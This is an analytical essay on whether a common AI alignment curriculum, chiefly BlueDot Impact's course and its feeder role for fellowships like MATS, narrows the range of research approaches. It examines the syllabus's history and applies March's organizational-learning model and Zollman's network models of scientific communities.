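# Does a common alignment curriculum narrow the range of research approaches?

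## What new alignment researchers are taught, and what narrowing would mean

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers have not settled on a definition of alignment. Paul Christiano, an early researcher on training models from human feedback, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Adam Jones, in an article carried by BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals* podcast, instead describes systems that try to do "what their creators intend them to do". These are different targets when one company builds a model and another company's customers use it.

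Researchers work on the problem along several lines, which differ in method and often in what they take the problem to be:

- *Learning from human feedback*: people judge a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the outputs they prefer.
- *Scalable oversight*: ways to supervise a model on tasks too hard for an unaided person to check, for example by splitting the task up or having two models debate.
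- *Mechanistic interpretability*: study of a network's weights and internal representations to find out how it arrives at its outputs.
- *Evaluations and red-teaming*: tests for dangerous abilities and behaviour.
- *AI control*: safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against them.
- *Model organisms*: deliberately misaligned models, which researchers build so that they can study them.
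- *Agent foundations*: mathematical and philosophical theory about what agents are and what it would mean for a powerful one to be aligned.

Many newcomers first learn about these approaches in a short course, and several of the best-known courses derive from one syllabus. This raises the question of whether a common curriculum, meaning a reading list and course structure that a large share of newcomers go through, causes narrowing. Narrowing means that researchers pursue a smaller variety of approaches than they would have without the curriculum. The concern is greatest for unorthodox directions, which few researchers pursue and the usual courses omit or mention only briefly. No known study isolates the effect of an alignment course on what its graduates go on to research.

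### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

The common curriculum began as an attempt to fix a poorly attended reading group in Cambridge, where Jamie Bernardi ran casual discussions of technical safety papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and did not come back, while the regulars kept having to explain the same basic ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later founded BlueDot Impact with Bernardi, drew up a curriculum with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge working on the foundations of alignment. As Bernardi remembers it, they meant it as onboarding for that one group. After the pandemic began, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied to the second round.

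Before that, the reading had no set order. The standard advice in 2020 was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, and to talk to researchers. Bernardi complained that reading everything left everyone to build a mental framework from scratch, and that amateurs could not tell the seminal posts from the half-baked ones. Talking to researchers took up a lot of their time and favoured people confident enough to ask experts basic questions.

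By late 2021 the course had been renamed AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI being artificial general intelligence), and a single cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Groups of four to six discussed set readings for an hour and a half each week for eight weeks. BlueDot Impact has run the course since 2022. On the web page for the present version, *Technical AI Safety*, BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people and describes its courses as "the main entry point into the AI safety field". The page is meant to attract applicants, and the total probably overstates how many people have read the technical syllabus, because an earlier count of about 5,000, in BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, included people on its policy and biosecurity courses.

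University groups reuse the material. TAISI, a student group in Toronto, tells its fellows that their reading list is "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's. MAIA, a student group at MIT, has kept the old name. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) spends one week on outer alignment (whether the stated objective captures what people want) and another on inner alignment (whether the trained model adopts that objective), then covers threat models, oversight and interpretability. This order is closer to Ngo's original than that of BlueDot's current course. Neither group's list has a week on agent foundations.

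Fellowships are the usual next step after the course. BlueDot says it designed the course to make people strong candidates for several of them, including ARENA, a bootcamp in the engineering skills needed for alignment experiments, and MATS, where fellows do research under experienced mentors. MATS has grown quickly. Its *Winter 2023* page lists 58 fellows and 17 mentors in the 2022–23 cohort, and a cohort now has about 120 fellows and about 100 mentors, according to an analysis of MATS selection. The number of fellows per mentor therefore fell from more than three to just over one, which leaves room for more research agendas if the mentors hold different ones. MATS took in 446 fellows over its first four years and says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In autumn 2026 it moved to three fellowships a year.

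### Bernardi's case for one framework

Bernardi's reasons for defending the course are also reasons to think it might narrow the field. Bernardi argues that a field forms when people think about a problem together, "broadly oriented around the same framework", and that a course is an excellent way to bring this about. Whoever writes the curriculum frames the field's problems as they see them and helps other people adopt that framing quickly.

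Bernardi calls total consensus on the picture impossible, but argues that a definite curriculum gives people something to disagree with. Someone who can see what exists can more easily criticise it or notice what is missing.

Early critics answered that the source materials were already online and that serious people would find them. Bernardi partly agrees, since people who would work through the sources and reason from first principles would plausibly also make good researchers. But even able people lose a lot of time building their own curriculum and may miss important ideas, and a field eventually needs many people.

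The dispute is about how a shared framework affects the people who learn it. It may give them a common language for stating their disagreements, or a set of premises they stop noticing. Bernardi reports that people regularly told the organisers the course had raised the level of conversation in job interviews at leading alignment organisations. This evidence concerns only the quality of discussion, and such an improvement would be expected under either account. Bernardi also acknowledges that participants come because the topic already interests them, so it is unclear which steps they would have taken anyway.

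### What entered the syllabus and what left

The table follows the main topics through five versions.

| Topic | Late 2021 | Late 2022 | Early 2023 | June 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why AI might be misaligned | weeks 1–3 | weeks 1–3 | weeks 1–3 | weeks 1–2 | unit 1 |
| Human feedback | week 4 | week 4 | inside week 2 | week 3 | unit 2 |
| Scalable oversight | week 5 | week 5 | weeks 4–5 | week 4 | unit 2 |
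| Interpretability | half of week 6 | week 6 | week 6 | week 6 | unit 4 |
| Robustness and control | no week | no week | partly in week 5 | week 5 | unit 5 |
| Evaluations | no week | no week | no week | part of week 7 | unit 3 |
| Agent foundations | half of week 6 | part of week 7 | alternative week 7 | not covered | no unit |
| Governance | week 7 | part of week 7 | default week 7 | week 7, technical side only | separate course |

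In late 2021, interpretability and agent foundations shared a week titled "other paradigms". The agent foundations half consisted of two readings from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group most associated with that approach. By the syllabus's estimates, they took 55 minutes out of a little over twelve hours of required reading in the course, so the approach was already marginal in the curriculum before anyone removed it. It seems to have had a place from early on, since an undated *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from a Cambridge syllabus, includes MIRI's "Embedded agents" as required reading.

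The two halves of that week then parted. At the end of 2022 Ngo gave interpretability a week of its own, with five core readings, and moved agent foundations to the last week of reading, where it shared the time with governance and career advice. In the cohort of early 2023 it became an alternative that groups could pick in place of governance. Mitchell Reynolds, in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, notes that the group he facilitated picked it, against his own preference. One group proves little, but the demand was not zero. (The archived outline in BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023) lists governance and agent foundations as separate units, 7 and 8.)

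BlueDot ran no alignment course between March 2023 and March 2024, and when the course returned, it had dropped its session on agent foundations. One person who regretted the removal, and wanted to start a separate course on conceptual alignment, still called it reasonable. They argued that slow theoretical work matters less if powerful AI is near, and that most beginners wouldn't see why they were studying it.

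Three months later BlueDot added a session on robustness, unlearning and control. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that AI control fit poorly in the governance week, that the course lacked two "actively pursued research agendas", and that participants had asked about them. Those are sensible reasons for a teacher, but they could also create a feedback loop. If an approach enters the syllabus because many people pursue it, and more people pursue it because it is in the syllabus, an early lead can grow without anyone having judged the approach to be better.

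BlueDot has been open about the gaps. Among the readings for the final unit, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* included a page on what the course had left out, and BlueDot Impact there gives a few paragraphs each to:

- agent foundations;
- developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure changes during training;
- shard theory, which treats a trained agent as a bundle of context-dependent drives instead of the pursuer of one goal;
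- cooperative AI, on how several AI systems interact;
- model organisms of misalignment;
- technical moral philosophy, on what an advanced system should be aiming at;
- imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system copies people or infers their goals from what they do.

Some of these topics had never had a week in the course, but the last two had. Both were core material in 2021. Inverse reinforcement learning had moved to the optional readings by the end of 2022, and by 2024 both were on the list of omissions. The course has also added material in this area. Its first unit now assigns a reading on multi-agent risks, a topic close to cooperative AI.

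A paragraph and a link may not do much for an approach. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that it was rare for more than 20 participants to read any given optional resource. For most people, then, the curriculum is just the core list, and Jones concluded that BlueDot should spend most of its effort there.

### Four routes to narrowing

A course could narrow a field by four different routes, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

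The first is shared beliefs. Participants adopt the same account of the problem, and approaches that start from a different account stop looking sensible to them. Ngo's syllabus included a discussion prompt meant to guard against this. Participants consider how far a future change of paradigm would undermine the readings, most of which assume deep learning.

A shared list of research options can narrow choices even when beliefs stay diverse, because people choose among the options they know of. Someone who has never heard of developmental interpretability will not apply to work on it. The present course comes close to providing such a list. The last unit has a section headed "Choose your focus", and the optional documents in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 6* include the research areas that the funder Open Philanthropy wanted to support, the agenda of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team,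 and project proposals from Redwood Research, a laboratory known for AI control. Participants who go on to the follow-up project course see more options, because BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* of that course directs them to a broad review of technical safety work.

Selecting participants can narrow the range of approaches regardless of what the curriculum teaches. According to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment*, the organisers of the 2023 course were most excited about people well placed to do technical research, such as software engineers and students of computer science, mathematics or physics, though they expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds. A class with many software engineers may well turn to experiments on current models whatever it reads. Selection for fellowships can have a similar effect. Each MATS research stream reviewed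 its own applicants until the summer 2026 cohort, the first with a central review. If the central reviewers have similar preferences, those preferences now affect selection for every stream.

Finally, a course could narrow research through shared contacts. BlueDot says it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course". Its staff look for promising participants, introduce them to hiring managers and fellowship leads, and give small grants. A participant who rejected every argument in the readings could still end up working on interpretability because staff introduced them to people hiring for it.

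These are easy to confuse. Jones reports that participants "agreed probably too much" when groups voted on contested statements, and attributes this to statements that were not controversial enough. That may be right, but the readings may also have persuaded everyone, or the admissions process may have let in people who already agreed. A survey before the first session would separate persuasion from selection, because only selection would produce agreement that early. To test whether leaving an approach out of the curriculum matters, one could tell a random half of the participants about an omitted approach and see whether any of them take it up. The effect of contacts is harder to test because the groups that share readings also share a facilitator and an online forum.

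### Narrower than what?

Narrowing is a comparison, and the answer depends on what stands on the other side of it. There are at least three candidates.

One is unguided reading, which was the situation in 2020. It may have produced variety among the few who rebuilt the subject from first principles, but people left to themselves also tend to read whatever is popular. One participant in the first 2021 round had arrived thinking that a superintelligence must by nature pursue a goal, an assumption the participant saw in the best-known popular introductions. The participant learned from a course reading that this was open to question. Later that year, Ngo made another reading on the subject optional. The participant objected that the remaining required readings took goal-directedness for granted, and Ngo swapped in a text that discussed it. The course had widened the range of possibilities this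 person considered, but a small change to the required readings nearly narrowed it again for the next cohort.

Another is a field with several rival courses, and such courses already exist. Boaz Barak's course at Harvard, introduced in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), emphasizes measurement and scale. Stanford's published timetable (2025) for its own course includes sessions on social choice theory and formal methods, neither of which has a unit at BlueDot. A field with rival courses can be broad even if each course is narrow. Suppose five equally large courses each teach a single approach and all their graduates follow it. The field then has five approaches of equal size, just as it would if one common course taught all five and its graduates spread out evenly. But a wrong omission from a common course misleads every newcomer, compared with a fifth of them if it is from one of the five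 courses.

The third is a smaller field. Without an easy way in, some of those 10,000 people would never have started. The course may therefore reduce an approach's share of researchers but increase the number who work on it, so we need to say which we are measuring.

### Counting approaches

A simple tally of approaches is a poor measure, because it gives an approach with two researchers the same weight as one with two thousand. A better one is the effective number of approaches: the number of equally sized approaches that would give the same concentration as the real distribution. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of researchers working on each approach, then

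effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²).

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two researchers, drawn at random with replacement, work on the same approach. If ten approaches each have 10% of researchers, the sum is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the effective number is 10. If one approach has 55% and the other nine have 5% each, the sum is 0.3025 + 9 × 0.0025 = 0.325, and the effective number falls to about 3.1. The field still has ten approaches, but it is about as concentrated as one divided equally among three.

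One weakness of the measure is that it depends on how approaches are grouped. If the 55% turn out to be doing five distinct things, at 11% each, the sum of squared shares drops to 0.083 and the effective number rises to about 12, even though nobody has changed what they do. BlueDot's 2025 redesign is an example of how grouping matters. After more than 50 interviews with experts, its staff sorted AI safety work into five layers of defence, from preventing dangerous training runs to helping society adapt, and argued that every layer needs people because nobody knows which will hold. The planned set of courses was broader when counted by layers, but within technical alignment, agent foundations came no closer to having a unit in the curriculum during the same period.

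The other weakness is that the measure barely reflects small approaches. An approach with 1% of researchers adds 0.0001 to the sum, so its disappearance would hardly change the result. People fear this kind of loss for unorthodox directions, and detecting it requires looking at each direction separately.

Share and headcount can also move in opposite directions. If a field grows from 100 people to 1,000 while an approach's share falls from 20% to 5%, the approach still grows from 20 researchers to 50. Whether that is a loss depends on what the approach needs. A line of theory that needs a few dozen people who read each other's work is better off, but it may be worse off if it competes for jobs, grants and attention that go out roughly in proportion to size.

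Even the gain in headcount depends on how large the field would be without the course, since it might have grown anyway. At its old 20% share, the approach would have 50 people in a field of 250, as many as it has now in a field of 1,000. So if the field would have 250 researchers or fewer without the course, the course hasn't reduced the approach's headcount. If the field would have grown to 400 anyway, the approach would have had 80 people, 30 more than it has now.

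## Models of newcomers learning an organization's beliefs

A fall in the effective number of approaches would matter little if only the worse approaches disappeared, but it would matter more if good ideas were lost too. The best-known model of whether a group loses good ideas by training its newcomers quickly comes from the study of organizations. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization that teaches its members a set of received beliefs and also revises those beliefs by learning from the members. The paper is about the balance between exploration (trying uncertain alternatives) and exploitation (using what already looks best). Newcomers exploit what the organization knows when they adopt the received beliefs, and they keep alternatives available when they hold on to different ones.

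### How the model works

The model represents reality as 30 independent dimensions, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The organization has 50 members, and each member believes 1, −1 or 0 on every dimension, where 0 means no opinion. These beliefs start out random, so on average a third are right, a third are wrong and a third are 0. The organization also has a code, its body of received beliefs, which starts at 0 on every dimension.

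Two things happen in each period:

- *Members learn from the code.* Where the code has an opinion and a member's belief differs from it, the member switches to the code's belief with probability *p*₁, the socialization rate.
- *The code learns from members.* The simulation picks out the members who are right on more dimensions than the code is, and finds the majority view in this superior group on each dimension. If the code differs from that majority, it stays unchanged with probability (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ. Here *p*₂ is the code's learning rate, and *k* is the number of people in the superior group who differ from the code minus the number who agree with it.

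Suppose a member holds a correct belief that the code contradicts. If the code doesn't change, the belief survives two periods with probability (1 − *p*₁)². That is 0.81 when socialization is slow (*p*₁ = 0.1) and 0.01 when it is fast (*p*₁ = 0.9). If ten members start with the correct belief, about eight still hold it after two periods of slow socialization, but most likely none do if socialization is fast.

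Suppose the superior group has seven people, of whom five differ from the code and two agree with it, so that *k* = 3. With *p*₂ = 0.5, the code stays unchanged with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and changes with probability 0.875. But if only two of the seven differ, the code keeps its belief however high *p*₂ is, so a correct view held by a minority of the group can't enter the code yet. As the code improves, fewer members know more than it does, and the view may gain a majority in the smaller superior group if somebody still holds it by then.

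Nobody in the model observes reality. It affects learning only when the simulation selects the members who are better informed than the code. The code copies the majority view of that group and the members copy the code, with errors passed on both ways, so all improvement comes from the selection. Rodan (2005), in *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, points out that the group can therefore learn where no member could learn alone. Eventually everyone shares the code's beliefs, right or wrong, and nothing changes after that.

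### Slow learners and fast learners

March ran each setting 80 times and compared the organization's knowledge once beliefs had settled. Slower socialization led to more knowledge, and by far the best combination was slow socialization with a fast-learning code. The code learns only from members whose beliefs differ from it. Members who adapt quickly gain knowledge at first, because the code is closer to the truth than the average member is, but once they agree with the code they can no longer correct it.

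In the model, frequent revision of the code does not make up for fast socialization. When socialization is fast, a slower-learning code ends up with more knowledge, probably because a fast-learning code settles on the early majority view and the members copy that view before anyone can improve on it.

A mix of fast and slow learners also does better than a uniform population with the same average learning rate. For example, everyone in one organization might have *p*₁ = 0.5, while in another half the members have 0.9 and half have 0.1. In the uniform organization, about 3% of members who start with a belief that the code contradicts throughout still hold it after five periods. In the mixed one about 30% do, nearly all of them slow learners.

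Until beliefs settle, fast learners benefit from having slow learners around but don't benefit them in return. March concludes that members who choose their own rate have no obvious reason to learn slowly, and that "rapid socialization may hurt the socializers even as it helps the socialized". Alignment newcomers may face similar incentives. Mastering the standard readings helps someone who wants a fellowship, even if the field would be better off with a few people who hadn't mastered them.

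These comparisons look only at final states, and fast socialization reaches its final state sooner. Walker (2018), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, a master's thesis that extends the model, argues that measuring only the end point unfairly favours exploration because it ignores how slowly knowledge rises along the way. Walker instead averages knowledge over the whole run. The choice of measure matters for alignment if powerful AI may arrive soon, because the field may not have time to reach the higher level of knowledge that slow socialization would eventually produce.

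### Turnover and a changing reality

In each period, every member has a probability *p*₃ of leaving, and a newcomer with random beliefs replaces anyone who leaves. Newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, so this turnover lowers the average member's knowledge. But when socialization was fast, moderate turnover improved the code's knowledge after 20 periods. Most of what long-serving members know is already in the code, while a newcomer is occasionally right where the code is wrong. When socialization was slow, turnover only did harm, because the organization made too little use of what it knew.

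Turnover matters more when reality changes. March let each of the 30 dimensions flip with probability *p*₄ = 0.02 per period, an average of 0.6 flips per period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose and then decayed to chance, because once all the members agreed, nobody held a belief that could correct the code. The decay is fast. A code that was right on every dimension and then stopped changing would be right on only about 57% of them 50 periods later, when guessing would give 50%. With *p*₃ = 0.1, or about five replacements per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge.

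AI systems and training methods change, and recent changes of direction in interpretability may be an example of the field's reality moving. A steady flow of newcomers should then help. But March's result depends on newcomers arriving with beliefs unrelated to the code. Recruits closer to it, he writes, "would significantly reduce the efficiency of turnover as a source of exploration". March did not simulate this case, but the effect follows from the model's rules. A recruit who had spent one period under a code at *p*₁ = 0.9 before joining would keep, on average, a tenth of the beliefs on which they differed from it.

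A preparatory course may have a similar effect, since fellows who have taken one may already know the code when they arrive. A growing intake may therefore bring less variety than its size suggests. How much less depends on how strongly the course changed the fellows' views, which nobody has measured.

### A syllabus as a code

A syllabus resembles the code in that people learn from it and it can change in response to those who disagree with it. Ngo, for example, replaced a required reading after a participant objected. The other parts of the model have counterparts too, though some fit poorly.

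| In the model | In alignment training | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| The code | The core readings and their account of the problem | Mentors, funders and laboratories also pass on received beliefs |
| Socialization rate, *p*₁ | How readily participants give up views that conflict with the readings | Participants may have agreed before they started |
| The code's learning rate, *p*₂ | How readily organisers revise the syllabus | Organisers can add a minority view on purpose |
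| The superior group | The people whose advice organisers follow | Nobody can check these people's beliefs against the truth |
| Turnover, *p*₃ | Newcomers taking the place of people who leave | The field is growing, and many newcomers have already taken the course |
| Changing reality, *p*₄ | Changes in AI that make earlier findings obsolete | One change may overturn many beliefs at once |

The superior group is the part of the model that least resembles a curriculum. In every period the simulation identifies exactly which members are better informed than the code, whereas course organizers have to rely on signs such as reputation and experience. Rodan, working from March's original program, tested the effect of choosing the people who shape the code by length of service. In a stable reality this did only slight damage as long as knowledge was still given some weight, because long-serving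 members tend to know more. In a changing reality, learning fell steadily as seniority gained weight. An organization that used seniority alone learned nothing. Prominence in alignment research is different from seniority, but if it is only loosely related to being right, a syllabus that follows prominent researchers will improve less than the model suggests.

The model is too pessimistic in another way, because its members gather no new evidence. Once the members and the code have both lost a belief, it returns only if a newcomer happens to hold it. An alignment researcher can run an experiment and revive an idea that everyone had dropped. Models of the Zollman effect, in which a community with fewer communication links reaches the truth more often, do include researchers who collect evidence.

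The dimensions are also independent of each other, so the code can take one correct belief from one member and a second from another, and each improves its knowledge without the other. The parts of a research approach depend more on each other. For example, the mathematics of agent foundations may be of little use to someone who rejects that field's picture of what an agent is.

This is also why March's model is not an "NK" model. In an NK model, a solution has N parts, and the value of each part depends on K others, so an organization can get stuck on a mediocre solution because every small change makes things worse. In March's model, correcting any single belief is always an improvement, and the organization gets stuck because nobody holds the correct belief any more. *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation* (Chanda, Ray and McKelvey, 2018) lists NK models separately from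 the extensions of March's. If research approaches are packages whose parts depend on each other, March's model may understate the harm from narrowing, since losing one part could make the others useless.

### Which results survive

Chanda and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from the article's description and ran each setting 10,000 times. The advantages of slow socialization and of mixed learning rates both held. They later obtained March's program and found steps that the article does not mention, but leaving these out changed the numbers only slightly. Because of such problems, Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, argue for rebuilding a model independently even when its program is public.

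The advantage of slow learning depends on what members believe at the start. Chanda and colleagues replaced a share of the initial beliefs with wrong ones. Once that share passed about 10%, organizations made up mostly of fast learners did better than those made up mostly of slow ones. At 15%, the code ended up right on about 35% of dimensions with mostly fast learners and about 17% with mostly slow ones. With the original beliefs, mixed organizations had reached over 70%.

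Overwriting 15% of beliefs lowers the share of correct beliefs from 33% to about 28% and raises the share of wrong ones from 33% to about 43%. Because the code follows majorities, this modest tilt towards error was enough to make it wrong on 84% of dimensions and right on 7% after two periods. From then on, the longer members learned from the code, the more correct beliefs they lost. The process ended sooner when most members were fast learners.

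So the case for preserving newcomers' views depends on newcomers not all making the same mistake. Some probably do share a mistake, for instance because they have read the same popular introductions. Correcting a common misconception in a course could improve the field's knowledge even as it makes participants' beliefs more alike. But the simulation is only loosely comparable to an alignment course, because its code starts empty and gets its errors from the members, whereas experienced researchers wrote the alignment syllabus.

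Rodan found that turnover sets a second limit. Slow socialization was better only when turnover was below 0.3% of members per period in a stable reality and 0.1% in a changing one. Fast socialization was better above about 3% in a stable reality and about 10% in a changing one. When newcomers keep bringing in different beliefs, the organization no longer runs out of variety, and fast socialization mainly spreads what it has already learned.

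This result may be less encouraging than it looks for a field with many newcomers and an efficient course, because newcomers in these simulations can influence the code before it influences them. In Walker's program, for example, replacements join at the end of a period, and when the code updates in every period, it does so at the start of the next one, before anyone learns from it. Course participants, by contrast, study the syllabus before they do any research that could change it. Some of their original views still reach the organisers through discussions and feedback, and how organisers use these may matter more than how fast they teach.

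Rodan also let members experiment by replacing a belief with a random one. When reality was changing and turnover was zero, only unrestricted experimentation kept the organization learning. Limiting experiments to dimensions where the code contained no belief kept knowledge below 10%, even with slow socialization. A course that encourages participants to work only on questions the syllabus marks as open would be similarly restrictive. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since researchers don't choose their experiments at random.

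### Separate groups with a few links

Another set of extensions lets people learn directly from each other. Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) removed the code in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*. Each person belonged to a group of seven and learned from the majority view among contacts who outperformed them. Beliefs came in blocks of five, and a block scored nothing unless all five were right, so the model also partly captures how research approaches come as packages.

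The best results came when about 10% of links ran between groups. With more links, beliefs became uniform sooner and the final result was worse. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average score was about 37 out of 100. With no links between groups, the score was near zero because good ideas could not spread beyond the group that had them. The published version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), is the usual reference for this result.

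Walker roughly reproduced the pattern in a simulation where each belief counted separately, so the pattern does not depend on the blocks. Loosely linked teams did much better than isolated ones and slightly better than tightly linked ones. But the advantage over tightly linked teams vanished when Walker added a code that everyone learned from in every period. University alignment groups may look like semi-isolated teams because they have their own members and discussions. But if they all teach from nearly the same list, they share a code, and keeping them apart may preserve little variety.

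The result also depends on whom people imitate. Walker reports that in the model by Fang and colleagues, the benefit of semi-isolation shrinks, and tends to reverse, when people copy only their best contact instead of the majority of contacts who perform better than they do. Separate groups may therefore not help if most newcomers imitate one admired laboratory.

*Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model* (Miller, Zhao and Calantone, 2006) models tacit knowledge, which people can pass on only through direct contact. Chanda and colleagues report its finding that learning from distant people becomes redundant if the code already carries knowledge between them. A shared syllabus may likewise be the main way written ideas spread between groups. Tacit skills, such as judging which problems are worth pursuing, would still depend on mentors, and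 could remain varied if the mentors differ.

### When only the best result counts

So far the measure of success has been how much the organization knows. For a research field, the quality of its best result may matter more. March's article also contains a second, simpler model, in which organizations compete to come first and each one's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution. Against a single rival, an organization with a higher average has the advantage whatever its variability. As the number of rivals grows, variability matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant.

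The same logic applies to the best result in a whole field. In an invented example, the value of each researcher's work is an independent draw from a distribution. Without a course, the distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A course raises the mean to 0.5 but lowers the standard deviation to 0.7.

| Researchers | Expected best result without the course | Expected best result with the course |
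|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.26 |

The course clearly helps with one researcher. With ten it makes almost no difference, and with a hundred it lowers the expected best result, even though the average researcher does better work. But training doesn't always reduce variability. March notes that a new body of knowledge can raise both the average and the spread, and a course that introduces people to approaches they had never heard of might do that.

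March illustrates the value of unusual work with a remark by the scientist Michael Polanyi, who said that he would not have conceived one of his theories if he had been more familiar with current physics, because he would have known the "powerful, false objections" to it. The story shows that ignorance can help a researcher, but not how often it does, because people whose ignorance led them nowhere seldom write about it.

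Whether variability is desirable also depends on the field's goal. If one good solution to alignment would be enough, the best result matters most, and variability is valuable. But March points out that variability hurts a competitor trying to avoid finishing near the bottom. If the main danger is that a developer relies on a flawed safety method, the worst work matters too, and training that makes research more uniform could reduce the risk.

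## Models of researchers who learn from each other's results

Philosophers of science have studied models in which researchers, unlike the members of March's organization, test ideas and learn from each other's results. In these models, evidence about an approach comes only from the people who work on it. A community can drop a good approach after a run of unlucky results and never discover the mistake, because nobody is left to test it.

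The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal introduced the model in 1998. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, applied it to science and found that communities often reached the truth more reliably when their members saw fewer of each other's results.

### How the model works

Researchers choose between an established method and a new one. Economists call this a bandit problem, after the slang for slot machines, because a gambler can learn which of two machines pays better only by playing them. Everyone knows that the established method succeeds half the time. The new method succeeds slightly more or slightly less often than that, and nobody knows which. In Zollman's simulations it was in fact better, with a success rate of 0.501. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new method is better. Each round then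 has three steps:

1. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 use the new method, and the rest use the established one.
2. Each researcher tries the chosen method 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. Each researcher looks at their own results and those of the people they are linked to, and updates their belief by Bayes's rule.

To update the odds that the new method is better, Bayes's rule multiplies them by the probability of the results if it is better, divided by their probability if it is worse. Results from the established method leave the odds unchanged, since its success rate is already known. A run ends in failure when everyone's belief is below 0.5, because no new evidence can then arrive. It ends in success when everyone's belief is above 0.9999.

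Zollman illustrates the problem with four medical researchers who think the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one is 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get a disappointing result, which has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Each result multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds, so the two results lower the most optimistic researcher's odds from 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. All four now prefer the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one again. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the colleague's result, their probability would have fallen only to about 0.56, and they would have run another experiment.

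The researchers in this example reason soundly about the evidence, but they are short-sighted because they never test a method they think is worse just to learn more about it.

### Fewer links

Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, each researcher is linked to two neighbours. A wheel adds a central researcher linked to everyone, and a complete network links everyone to everyone else. In 10,000 runs for each network and number of researchers, the cycle found the better method most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. With ten researchers, the cycle succeeded in about 97% of runs and the complete network in about 89%. But when the complete network succeeded, it needed far fewer rounds.

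The wheel comes from a result by Bala and Goyal. They proved that an infinitely long line of researchers, each of whom sees only the nearest neighbours' results, always finds the better method. If the line also has a "royal family", a few people whose results everyone sees, it can fail, because bad luck in the royal family misleads everyone. Zollman tested whether the danger lies in having a few very prominent researchers by simulating every possible network of up to six people. Among the six-person networks, inequality in the number of links had no correlation with success. The best predictor was density, the share of possible links that exist, and denser networks did worse. A community therefore becomes less reliable if everyone switches from following one famous laboratory to following every laboratory.

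Sparse networks do better because they limit how far disappointing results spread. Zollman compared a complete six-person network with the most reliable one of the same size. After disappointing results, about four times as many people changed methods in the complete network. When only one person was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

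Sparse networks also slow the spread of accurate results, which is why they take longer to reach a conclusion. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the network in two. The five fastest networks had every possible link or were missing at most three. Zollman does not recommend favoring either reliability or speed, since the right balance depends on how much harm a delay would do.

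The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences in this model. If the new method is worse, researchers in every network eventually drop it, and the links between them affect only how soon. Too much enthusiasm for an unorthodox direction therefore just wastes time. The only permanent mistake is to abandon a new method that is better, which can happen when researchers have too little enthusiasm for it.

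### Strong opinions

In 2010 Zollman published a version in which researchers are unsure about the success rates of both methods. Each researcher's opinion of a method is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), where *a* and *b* work like counts of successes and failures the researcher has already seen. The expected success rate is *a* / (*a* + *b*). After *s* new successes and *f* new failures, the opinion becomes Beta(*a* + *s*, *b* + *f*). A researcher with a large *a* + *b* has a strong opinion, which new results change slowly.

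When *a* and *b* started between 0 and 4, a single experiment outweighed them, and the cycle was again the most reliable network. Zollman then let them start as high as 7,000, and in groups of seven the ranking reversed. The complete network did best because people with strong opinions kept testing a method despite bad early results, and wide sharing later helped them agree. On the cycle, many groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

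In these models, researchers who have strong opinions and few links to others are slow to recognise a better method. Suppose the established method succeeds half the time, the new one succeeds 60% of the time, and a sceptic's opinion of the new one is Beta(200, 300), which has a mean of 0.4. Each person testing the new method runs ten trials per round. With typical results, the sceptic's estimate reaches 0.5 after about ten rounds if the sceptic sees the results of five testers, but takes about fifty rounds if the sceptic sees only one tester's results.

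Zollman concluded that a research community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for the alternatives to be tested and then gives way to consensus. Either few links between researchers or strong opinions can provide it, but the two together make the disagreement last too long.

### Which part a curriculum changes

A curriculum could change the links between researchers, their starting beliefs, or the evidence they have all seen. Zollman varied the first two. Shared evidence may matter more when the curriculum is a reading list, and its effects differ from those of links.

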